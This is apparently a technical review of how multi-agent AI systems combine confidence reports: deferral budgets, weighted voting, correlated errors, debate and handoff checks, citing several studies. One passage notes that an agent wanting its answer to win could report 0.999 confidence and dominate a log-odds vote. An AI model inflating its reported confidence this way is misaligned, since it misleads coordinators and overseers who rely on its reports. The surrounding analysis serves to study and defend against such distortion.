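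The user sets a budget for wrong actions, meaning the largest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. The system subtracts δ from this budget, and another 0.02 for information lost by reducing the discussion to two numbers, which leaves α. The system acts if the bound is at least 1 − α. Otherwise it continues the discussion, and if the bound is still below this threshold after the last round, it hands the question to a person. With a budget of 0.20, α is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.85, so the system would act on a bound of 0.87.

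The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the past ones, the allowance for dissimilarity is large enough, and using only the two numbers loses no more information than assumed. Wang and colleagues test these assumptions but can't prove them. The guarantee covers wrong actions as a share of all questions, so the error rate among the questions the system acts on can be higher.

| Benchmark | Error if the system always answers | Budget | Share acted on | Error when acting | Wrong actions, share of all questions |
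|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the system used only 9 to 12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks. But they chose the budgets on training data so that the system would use at most 10%, and every budget is larger than the error from always answering, so a system that never deferred would also have met them all. The bound is so cautious that the system couldn't act on a budget below about 12.7%, even if all 512 similar answers were correct and the allowance were zero.

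The bound also doesn't pick better questions to act on than a simple confidence threshold does. When Wang and colleagues tuned such a threshold to act as often as their method on the first four benchmarks, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of their method's. They say the advantage of their method is that the rule can be set from a stated budget before deployment, without searching for a threshold on each task. That would be useful to a coordinator that has to justify its rule in advance, if it can tolerate budgets of this size.

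## Weighting votes by reliability

When several agents answer the same question, the coordinator can combine their answers by vote. The classic result about such votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that a question has two possible answers, that every voter is right with the same probability p above one half, and that voters err independently. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) restates the theorem's conclusion that, under these assumptions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

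If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three voters is right 64.8% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally reliable, but agents rarely are. Later versions allow unequal voters, and according to Karge a large group still converges on the right answer if its average reliability is above one half. In a small group, however, the majority can be less reliable than the best member. If agents A, B and C in the running example vote on yes-or-no questions and are right 80%, 60% and 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the coordinator would do better to ask A alone. A's vote should clearly count for more than the others, but the coordinator still has to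 work out how much more.

### The best weights when the probabilities are right

The answer follows from Bayes' rule under these assumptions:

- Exactly one of two answers is correct, and before the vote both are equally likely.
- Agent i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct, and the coordinator knows pᵢ.
- Once the correct answer is fixed, one agent's vote gives no information about another's.
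- Both kinds of mistake are equally costly.

If "yes" is correct, the probability of the votes that the coordinator sees is the product of pᵢ for every agent that voted yes and 1 − pᵢ for every agent that voted no. If "no" is correct, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. Dividing one product by the other gives the odds that yes is correct, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = Σ wᵢ over yes votes − Σ wᵢ over no votes, with wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

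The coordinator should choose yes if the total is positive. This rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so no other rule based on the same votes can be right more often. It is usually credited to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984). An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because its yes is evidence for no.

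Suppose A and C say yes and B says no. Their true log-odds weights are 1.39 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.85 for C. The total is 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86 that yes is correct. A's weight is larger than those of B and C combined, so the best vote always follows A and is right 80% of the time.

Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If yes is correct with probability π before anyone votes, the coordinator adds ln(π / (1 − π)) to the total. For example, if only one such question in ten has the answer yes, this adds −2.20, and the probability of yes in the example drops from 0.86 to 0.41. (Agents may already have allowed for the rarity of yes in the confidence they report. Every report then includes it, and the coordinator has to make sure it counts only once.) If a wrong yes does more harm than a wrong no, the total has to exceed the logarithm of the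 ratio of the first harm to the second, instead of zero. The independence assumption is much harder to relax, and agents built on similar models often violate it by making the same mistakes.

With m possible answers, the simplest extension assumes that an agent that errs is equally likely to pick any of the m − 1 wrong answers. The weight becomes

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) + ln(m − 1),

and the coordinator picks the answer with the largest total. Agreement now counts for more. Suppose A gives one answer and B and C agree on another. With two options A wins, by 1.39 to 1.25. With five options B and C win, by 4.02 to 2.77, because two agents that err independently are unlikely to land on the same wrong answer. Real wrong answers aren't equally tempting, though, and if most errors fall on one popular mistake, agreement proves much less than this formula implies.

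### How one overconfident report decides the vote

The coordinator doesn't know the true probabilities. If it puts the reported ones into the same formula, the weights become 1.39 for A, 2.94 for B and 0.20 for C. B's "no" vote then outweighs the two "yes" votes, and the formula gives a probability of 0.80 that "no" is correct, when the true probability is 0.14.

B also outweighs A and C together on all the other questions, so the coordinator follows B alone and is right 60% of the time. Compared with a simple majority, perfect weights would have raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and the false reports lowered it by 18.8.

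The damage is so large because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a report from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 0.44 to an agent's weight, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. A report of exactly 1 has infinite weight and decides the vote whatever the other agents report. The best rule for calibrated reports is therefore also the most vulnerable to overconfidence, which is a practical problem because many agents overstate their chances. The problem is worse if an agent wants its own answer to win, because it can simply report 0.999.

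Using the reported confidence itself as the weight is much safer. A and C then have a combined weight of 1.35 against B's 0.95, so yes wins. But it is safer because the reports have little effect on the result. If all reports lie between 0.5 and 1, no agent's weight can exceed the sum of two others, so with three voters and two options the result is always the same as an ordinary majority vote. With more voters, the weights can change the result only when the vote is fairly close.

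### Clipping, equal votes and track records

| Weights | A | B | C | Answer when only B says no | Right in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 78.8% |
| Reported confidence | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Yes | 78.8% |
| Log-odds of reports | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0.20 | No | 60.0% |
| Log-odds, reports clipped at 0.90 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.20 | No | 60.0% |
| Log-odds, reports clipped at 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.20 | Yes | 78.8% |
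| Log-odds of true success rates | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.85 | Yes | 80.0% |

Clipping treats every report above a ceiling as if it were at the ceiling. This limits the influence of any one report, but the coordinator has to guess where to set the ceiling. Here, clipping helps only if the ceiling is below 0.83, so that A and C together outweigh B. A low ceiling also discards real expertise. If all three reports had been true, following B would have been right 95% of the time, and clipping at 0.80 would have reduced that to 88.7%. Clipping therefore makes sense when there are no past outcomes to learn from and a few extreme reports are the main worry.

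Recalibration gives the best weights if the record is long enough. In the running example, a coordinator that estimates each agent's success rate from that agent's last 20 outcomes and weights votes by the log-odds of those estimates is right about 78% of the time, slightly less often than with equal votes. Luck in the sample sometimes makes it follow C alone, or even B alone. With 100 outcomes per agent, its accuracy rises to about 79.5%. Weighting can add little here because the agents are fairly similar. If one agent were right 95% of the time and the others 60%, even a short record would usually be enough to show which agent to follow.

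A simpler alternative is to ignore the reports and weight each agent by its long-run accuracy. In the running example this is the same as recalibration, because each agent always reports the same number. The two differ when reports vary with the question. Take the version of A that is right on 95% of routine questions and 65% of hard ones, and assume B and C do equally well on both kinds. Weights from long-run accuracy always follow A and are right 80% of the time. If A reports 0.95 and 0.65 accurately, the log-odds rule follows A on routine questions and takes a majority on hard ones, which raises the overall accuracy to about 83.5%. An agent whose reports don't separate easy from hard questions offers no such gain, and its long-run accuracy is then the better guide because it is a single number and easier to estimate. (Betting markets arrive at weights based on past results by a different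 route, since agents that bet well have more money to bet with.)

Equal votes remain a strong choice for agents with similar ability or no track record, but they do badly when one agent is much better than the rest.

### Letting weak agents abstain

Abstention is a crude form of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. Karge proves a jury theorem for agents that learn how reliable they are and vote only if they consider themselves good enough. Each agent has a fixed but unknown probability pᵢ of answering a random task correctly. During the learning phase, the first T − 1 of T tasks, every agent answers privately and finds out whether it was right. Only votes cast on the last task count.

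An agent's belief about its own pᵢ is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown probability, with parameters α and β. The agent adds 1 to α after a correct answer and 1 to β after a wrong one. Its confidence is the probability, under this distribution, that pᵢ is above one half. An agent that starts from α = β = 1 and gets three answers right and two wrong has α = 4 and β = 3, so its confidence is 0.66. It would vote if the threshold were 0.5 and abstain if it were 0.75. This confidence describes the agent's general competence, so at any given point it is the same for every question, unlike the answer confidence that the other rules use.

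Let vᵢ be the probability that agent i votes on the final task. The theorem says that the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−(Σ (2pᵢ − 1)vᵢ)² / (2 Σ ((T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4))).

The sum in the numerator is the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones, and it must be positive for the bound to apply. The proof also requires two options, fixed competence and independent errors, and assumes agents learn whether they were right even on tasks where they would have abstained.

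The guarantee is weak for groups of realistic size. One of Karge's simulated settings has 50 agents, 19 learning tasks and a threshold of 0.5. Half the agents are right 75% of the time and half 35% of the time. If they all start from α = β = 1, the good agents vote 99% of the time and the poor ones 9%. The formula then guarantees a success rate of only 17%, but the actual rate is about 99% by a normal approximation, compared with about 73% if everybody votes. In Karge's simulations, too, groups that could abstain did better than the theorem guaranteed and better than groups in which everyone voted, except when the threshold was so high that even the good agents could not become confident enough to vote.

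Karge also extends Condorcet's limit, claiming that the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the group grows if two conditions hold. Average competence must stay above one half by some fixed margin, and every agent with pᵢ of at least one half must have at least some minimum chance of voting. As stated, these conditions seem too weak if agents can start with different beliefs. For example, the good agents might start out so pessimistic that they vote 2% of the time, and the poor ones so optimistic that they always vote. Average competence is still 55%, but each pair of one good and one poor agent adds 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.3 = −0.29 to the expected lead, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong. The result does hold if all agents share the same starting belief and threshold. Karge tried starting beliefs that ran opposite to the agents' abilities, and abstention still helped, presumably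 because 19 outcomes were enough to correct them.

Karge leaves testing this scheme on language models for future work, and nobody has done it yet. A coordinator could also let agents abstain when their reported confidence is low, which requires no learning phase but has the same weakness as log-odds weights. In the running example, a cut-off of 0.90 would leave B as the only voter.

### Why calibrated confidence may not help a vote

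Many systems vote over repeated attempts by a single model instead of over different agents, and good calibration can then be useless for weighting votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. The model reports a confidence of 0.95 on every attempt at an easy question and 0.05 on every attempt at a hard one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all attempts at the same question get the same weight. The weighted vote is therefore the same as a majority vote, and it will nearly always be wrong on the hard questions however many attempts the model makes.

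Weighted voting depends on confidence being higher for right answers than for wrong answers *to the same question*. ECE can't measure this because it pools attempts at different questions, and an ordinary AUROC mixes comparisons within a question with comparisons across questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore propose within-question discrimination, which measures how often the right attempt has the higher confidence among all pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question.

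They tested it on nine open models and four sets of reasoning questions. They weighted each attempt's vote in proportion to exp(cᵢ / T), where cᵢ is the attempt's confidence score and T is a temperature they tuned on a tenth of the data. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a very low one gives nearly all the weight to the most confident attempt. For example, two attempts with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have weights in the ratio 1.1 to 1 at T = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.05.

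| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Attempts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares ten weighted attempts with the number of unweighted attempts needed for the same accuracy. With P(True), the probability that the model gives to its answer being correct, ten weighted attempts did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones on average. The score with by far the lowest ECE helped least. Ranking the methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by how much they helped, though there were only four methods. Even the best score picked the right answer from a pair only 62% of the time, and at ten attempts it raised accuracy by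 1.1% in relative terms, so the benefit is mainly a saving in compute.

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026), calibration improved but the vote got worse. Four copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, each told to act as a different medical specialist, answered multiple-choice questions. Each agent then wrote four questions about factual claims in its own reasoning and answered them twice, once with that reasoning in view and once without. The system multiplied each agent's confidence by the share of its questions that got consistent answers, then scored each option by adding up the adjusted confidence of the agents that chose it.

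On 250 questions from the MedMCQA benchmark, this check reduced the ECE of the system's final confidence from 0.433 to 0.176, but accuracy fell from 46.8% to 44.0%. On 250 questions from MedQA, ECE fell from 0.336 to 0.091 and accuracy rose from 57.2% to 59.2%. The accuracy changes are only seven questions lost and five gained, so both could be due to chance. ECE fell because the check lowered average confidence from about 0.90 to about 0.55, close to the actual accuracy, which improves calibration whether or not the weights favour the right agents. Martinez used only questions on which the four agents had disagreed, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary medical questions.

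### Experiments with weighted votes

Confidence weighting is fairly new in language models. *ReConcile* (2023), a system in which different models discuss a question in rounds, compared three ways of choosing the team's answer: the single most confident agent, an unweighted majority, and a vote weighted by recalibrated confidence. The weighted vote did best. In more recent experiments without discussion, weighting has mostly helped too, but often only slightly.

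The largest gain from weighting votes among repeated attempts comes from a small test by Zhang and colleagues with gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They drew 16 answers to each question in eight classification tasks. An unweighted majority was right 73.1% of the time. Giving answers 3, 2 or 1 votes when the model called itself "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" raised accuracy to 75.3%, and using confidence scores from 0 to 10 as weights raised it to 78.3%. The finer scale produced more varied weights, which probably explains part of the difference between the two weighted results.

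The comparison with the majority is less clean, because the prompt for the unweighted vote didn't ask for confidence, and this difference could explain part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that removing the request for confidence didn't change accuracy in the open models they studied. That counts against this explanation, but gpt-4.1-nano wasn't one of those models. They present the voting result only as an illustration.

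In their work on training with a confidence margin, Wang and colleagues compared votes by three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, averaging the results over several benchmarks. One of these, the ordinary version, was trained on correctness alone. Confidence for the first two versions came from a probe of the model's internal state, while the third gave its confidence in words.

| Training | Single attempt | Majority | Confidence-weighted vote | Change from weighting |
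|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | +0.015 |
| Correctness only | 0.629 | 0.719 | 0.723 | +0.004 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.675 | −0.008 |

Voting added about ten points, and weighting the votes changed the result by at most one and a half points in either direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss in the last row to coarse confidence reports. Most of that model's confidence scores were close to zero, with a smaller cluster around 0.5, so a few attempts dominated each vote. The gains were mostly on hard benchmarks, where attempts disagreed more often.

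Some of the improvement may only be better tie-breaking. The model had four attempts at each problem, except in the two sets of AIME competition problems, where it had 32. Ties are common among four votes. The majority rule broke them at random, but with weighted votes almost any difference in confidence will break them. Even slightly informative weights would therefore break ties better than chance, without being good enough to overturn a clear majority.

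When there are many attempts, there is less left to gain. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) derived confidence from token probabilities, discarded the least confident 10% of attempts and weighted the others. Compared with an unweighted majority, this changed accuracy by between −0.21 and +0.73 points in different settings, with an average of +0.17. Its gain over a single attempt averaged 11.6 points, nearly all of which an ordinary majority would have achieved. The paper traces some losses to rare questions on which confidence was concentrated on a wrong answer. (MARGIN's gain of 14 points on BigCodeBench was over a vote with raw confidence, not over an unweighted majority.)

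*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces self-reported confidence with a record of how each model's past answers were graded. Nine models answer questions in nine scientific fields. A committee of other language models grades their past answers from −100 to 100 and attaches an uncertainty to each grade, and the averages for each model and field go into a table. For a new question, another model reads all the answers and this table, then writes a combined answer. The table below gives the average improvement over the nine models working alone.

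| Method | Improvement | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 4,830 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 3.7% | 4,830 |
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 5,360 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.4% | 15,310 |

Weighting votes by confidence did worse here than counting them equally. Both kinds of vote scored lower than GPT-4o alone in all nine fields, much as the majority of A, B and C is worse than A. Roundtable Policy beat the best single model in eight fields, by 1.4 to 6.2 points. The exception was biology, where all the models scored poorly and the combined answer scored below eight of the nine models.

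It's hard to say how much of the success is due to the record. Instead of counting votes, Roundtable Policy has a model read nine answers and write a new one, which can be better than any of them. Mixture-of-Agents, which passes answers through a network of models without such a record, improved by about as much, though at nearly three times the cost. The grades are also a weak point, because the same kind of committee built the record and judged the results. Yao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four other graders, and Roundtable Policy came first on these questions with all four.

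The length of the record made more difference than any other factor tested. With a single round of grades, the combined answers were worse than those of the average model working alone, but they kept improving with longer records, up to the longest tested.

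## Shared errors, debate and handoffs between agents

The log-odds rule treats every vote as independent evidence. Three copies of one agent might each be right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and report 0.70, so each is perfectly calibrated. If all three say yes, their log-odds add up to 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, or a 0.93 probability that yes is correct. That probability is accurate if the copies err independently, but if they always give the same answer, the extra votes add no information and the true probability is still 0.70.

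The agents' individual records look the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the coordinator has to know which questions the agents get wrong together. The table shows how much this matters for agents A, B and C, using their true success rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.70.

| How the errors overlap | Majority right | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 78.8% | 93.3% |
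| Questions that defeat A also defeat C, and questions that defeat C also defeat B | 70% | 75% |
| No two agents are ever wrong on the same question | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, the majority is right exactly when C is. The last row is possible because the three error rates add up to only 90%. The log-odds formula gives a unanimous vote a 0.93 probability of being right in every row.

### The effective number of voters

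Suppose n agents are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' results is ρ. The share of agents that are right then has variance

p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m independent agents the variance would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, three agents count as 1.9 independent ones, ten as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.26. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.33, however many agents the coordinator adds.

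The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. It also describes how much the share of correct votes varies, not how often the majority is right. Three agents that are each right 70% of the time, with ρ = 0.5, have an effective number of 1.5, but their majority could be right from 59.5% to 80.5% of the time. The majority does worst if the agents tend to fail in pairs, and best if they fail alone or all together. The effective number is therefore useful for judging when more agents will stop helping, but the coordinator still has to score the majority vote against outcomes to measure its accuracy.

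Estimating ρ requires a record of several agents on the same tasks. If A fails on 20 tasks in 100 and C fails on 30, including 19 of A's 20, then

ρ = (0.19 − 0.20 × 0.30) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71.

Part of any such correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two agents are each right on 95% of routine questions and 65% of hard ones, and their errors are independent within each type. Over an even mix of the two types, their errors still have a correlation of 0.14. The log-odds rule already accounts for this if each agent reports 0.95 on routine questions and 0.65 on hard ones, but it can't account for a misconception that both agents share and neither suspects.

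In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a regression to find what predicts the error correlation between pairs of agents. Communication between the agents was the strongest predictor, ahead of the underlying model.

### How discussion creates dependence

Suppose the three 70% agents err independently, then compare answers, and each adopts the majority's. Each agent is now right 78.4% of the time, but the vote count no longer shows how reliable an answer is. Before the discussion, a 3–0 vote was right 93% of the time and a 2–1 vote 70%. Afterwards every vote is 3–0. A coordinator that recalibrates each agent to 0.784 and adds up the log-odds assigns 0.98 confidence to every answer. It would do better to use the agents' answers from before the discussion.

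Real agents change their minds less completely. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model by Choi and colleagues (2025) in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. An agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's count. It then adds 1 to the matching count for each agent's answer, including its own.

Say five agents start with a count of 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. On average, three of the five give the right answer, so the expected belief in it after one round is

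(0.6 + 3) / (1 + 5) = 0.60,

the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. In this model, then, debate neither raises nor lowers an agent's expected accuracy.

Updating on the same answers makes the agents more alike, because luck in the first round raises or lowers all five beliefs together. After four updates, the correlation between two agents' results is 0.20, so the five agents count as only 2.8 independent ones. This correlation reduces the majority's accuracy, which falls from 68% on the first answers to 65% after a single update.

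### Weighting beliefs by confidence

Zhu and colleagues change the model by adding the speaker's confidence to the count instead of 1. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4 (a far cleaner separation than real agents show), the expected belief in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in one round. Under their theorem, the expected belief never falls, and sometimes rises, if the agents are identical, every agent hears every other, and right answers carry, on average, a larger share of the total confidence than their share of the answers.

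These conditions aren't quite sufficient, because the proof treats the average of a ratio as if it were the ratio of two averages. In one counterexample, two agents start with a count of 1 for each of two answers. Right answers have a confidence of 1 a fifth of the time and 0.01 otherwise, averaging 0.208, and wrong answers always have 0.2. The conditions hold, but the expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.500 to 0.491. The difference between the two kinds of average matters less once the agents' counts are large compared with what one round adds.

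The assumption that agents are more confident when they are right matters more in practice. If the numbers are swapped, so that wrong answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and right ones with 0.4, the expected belief in the first example falls from 0.60 to 0.49. This could happen in a group like Armstrong's models on BigCodeBench, where the more confident models tended to be less accurate.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea with five copies of a small model debating for five rounds. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to state its confidence from 0 to 10, with a logarithmic score as the reward, and to revise its answers based on other agents' answers and confidence. In some runs, they also sampled ten first answers and started the debate with five varied ones. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to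 91%. The table gives the average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority of five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Varied start, trained on correctness only | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with confidence, varied start | 76.0% | 70.8% |

As the model predicts, ordinary debate did worse than a vote on the first answers. Debate with confidence did better than the vote by 1.2 and 2.5 points, but it uses 25 answers instead of five, and its agents had extra training. The fairest comparison is between the two trained versions with a varied start, where confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The results have no error margins, so the smaller difference may be due to chance.

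It's also unclear how far the agents followed the theorem's weighting. During training, some stopped engaging with the others and only gave an answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree". In their one published example, about the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon, an agent dropped its own answer and adopted the correct one from an agent with a confidence of only 2. It then reported a confidence of 8, though no agent in the group had previously reported more than 3. The other agent's argument seems to have changed its answer, rather than the reported confidence, and the theorem's counting model doesn't account for the effect of arguments.

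Some systems limit which agents communicate with each other. In Gou and Liu (2026), *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, each agent receives messages from only a few others, chosen partly by their confidence and a running trust score. An agent's trust score rises when it agrees with the majority, and its final vote is weighted by that score multiplied by its confidence. Agreeing with the majority therefore adds a vote to that side and also increases the weight of the agent's vote, so an agent that is alone in being right loses influence.

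### Combining answers from before and after a debate

A two-agent debate produces four answers, each with its own confidence, because each agent answers before and after reading the other's reasoning. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) compares ways of turning these into one answer and one probability. Every method first recalibrates each agent's confidence on separate data.

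The weighted vote multiplies the log-odds of each of the four answers by a fitted weight and sums the results for each candidate answer. The alternative, gated fusion, first reduces the four answers to two. Each agent keeps its first answer unless the debate raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold. If the two answers agree, the system adds their log-odds. If they differ, it picks the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds. With confidences of 0.80 and 0.70, the combined confidence is 0.90 if the answers agree and 0.63 if they differ.

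The tests covered 30 pairs of open models, six on each of five benchmarks: yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), detecting an author's stance (VAST and EZStance), detecting hate speech (HatEval) and college-level questions from MMLU. The main measure, AUARC, is the average accuracy as the system discards more of its least confident answers. The table gives the change in AUARC, in points, relative to the better single agent, using the models' self-reported confidence.

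| Method | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −1.5 | −2.2 | −5.1 | −8.4 | +8.4 |
| Debate only after disagreement | +2.5 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Weighted vote over four answers | +7.1 | −2.5 | −2.6 | +0.3 | +12.5 |
| Gated fusion | +7.6 | +7.8 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

Gated fusion was more dependable, but the vote did best on MMLU, the only benchmark where ordinary debate also helped. The main benefit is knowing which answers to trust. Gated fusion's effect on F1, a measure of accuracy, ranged from −0.9 to +3.4 points, while ordinary debate lowered F1 on four of the five benchmarks.

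A weighted vote over only the two initial answers did much worse. Gated fusion had a higher AUARC for all 30 pairs when confidence came from token probabilities, and for 28 of 30 when the models stated it. Elahi and colleagues don't test why, but the reason may be their voting formula, which converts the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When both agents give the same answer, it is the only candidate and gets a probability of 1, however unsure the agents were. The four-answer vote has the same flaw, but only when all four answers agree, which happens less often.

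The missing debate answers are a less likely cause. Adding or subtracting the log-odds of the same two initial answers, without debate, scored within a median of 0.08 points of gated fusion when confidence came from token probabilities, and within 0.45 points when agents stated it. Elahi and colleagues conclude that the gate and the fusion both matter, but these small differences suggest that fusion produced most of the benefit.

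Fusion also counts shared evidence twice. To correct for this, Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds by a discount w, fitted on past outcomes. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the example, this median discount lowers the combined confidence of two agreeing agents, who report 0.80 and 0.70, from 0.90 to 0.81, barely more than the first agent's report alone. If dependence were the only fault and both agents were equally confident, a w of 0.65 would mean that two agents count as 1.3 independent ones, which implies ρ ≈ 0.54. The discount cut the average ECE of gated fusion with stated confidence from 0.112 to 0.063. It barely changed the ranking of answers.

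### Comparing agreement with and without communication

A single discount applies equally to a group whose members reached the same answer separately and one whose members copied each other. Huang and colleagues try to tell the two apart for each question with a method called CAGE-CAL. Vote share can also understate an answer's reliability, because a right answer can win with a modest share when wrong agents scatter over many answers. They saw this on school mathematics when agents answered separately. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, agents that passed answers along a chain instead showed high agreement on wrong answers.

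CAGE-CAL runs the same agents on the same question with and without communication and represents each run as a graph. Each agent is a node labelled with its confidence and whether it backs the winning answer. Links between pairs of agents record who could hear whom and how often the two were right or wrong together on similar past questions. Further links group agents that share an underlying model, a role or an answer. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers, and a second stage uses both lists and the difference between them to estimate the probability that the group's answer is correct. Training requires questions with known answers.

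The table shows averages over five benchmarks and five ways of organising the agents. The rows for CAGE-CAL add its components one at a time.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share, recalibrated | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| CAGE-CAL, graph with communication only | 0.070 | 0.813 |
| + graph without communication | 0.068 | 0.819 |
| + group links | 0.068 | 0.826 |
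| + Brier penalty in training (full method) | 0.056 | 0.836 |

Recalibrating the vote share corrected its level but did not make it better at distinguishing right group answers from wrong ones. The graphs distinguished them much better, but the comparison that gives the method its name added only 0.006 to the AUROC, less than the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from modelling how the agents were related in the run that produced the answer. Modelling only that run would spare a coordinator from running every question twice.

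The full method still worked fairly well on ways of organising agents that it hadn't seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.822. Huang and colleagues also used its estimates to choose among the answers from all five kinds of group. This raised accuracy from 65.2% for the best single kind to 67.2%, but required running all five.

### When to check another agent's answer

Agents often build on each other's work instead of answering the same question. One agent might look up which company made a product, and the next might use that answer to find the company's founder. If the first agent is right 80% of the time, and the second is right 90% of the time when given a right answer and never when given a wrong one, the final answer is right 72% of the time. A second agent that reports 90% confidence is calibrated for its own step but overconfident about the final answer.

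The second agent can trust what it receives or check it first, which is the same choice as acting on an answer or asking a person. If the answer is right with probability c, building on a wrong answer instead of a right one costs L, and a check costs k and always finds and corrects an error, checking pays if

(1 − c) · L > k, or c < 1 − k/L.

If an error costs $10 and a check costs $1, the second agent should check any answer with a probability of being correct below 0.90. It would check A's answers, reported at 0.80, and save $1.00 per answer on average. It would also check C's, reported at 0.55, and C's underconfidence would do no harm because the true 0.70 is below the threshold too. But it would accept B's answers, reported at 0.95, without checking them. B is wrong 40% of the time, so skipping the check costs $3.00 more per handoff than checking, on average.

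Real checks miss errors and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a check corrects an error with probability d and spoils a right answer with probability f, it pays if

(1 − c) · d · L > k + c · f · L.

With d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.90 to about 0.73, and checking A's answers is no longer worthwhile. Shared errors reduce d, because a checker with the same misconception will approve the mistake.

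### MASCAL, training agents to pass on their confidence

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to report confidence at a handoff and to use it. In their system, MASCAL, an upstream agent passes its answer, evidence and confidence to a downstream agent. All the agents start from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B.

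After answering, each agent writes a short analysis of what could be wrong. The system then computes the confidence from the model's scores for two special tokens that stand for high and low confidence:

c = σ(score for high − score for low).

Training uses three signals. The first rewards correct answers and applies to the reasoning and the answer. The second, a reward of 1 − (y − c)², applies only to the analysis, so the agent learns to write analyses that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The third, a logarithmic penalty, adjusts the confidence c directly. Because the rewards are separate, the agent can't improve its confidence reward by changing its answer.

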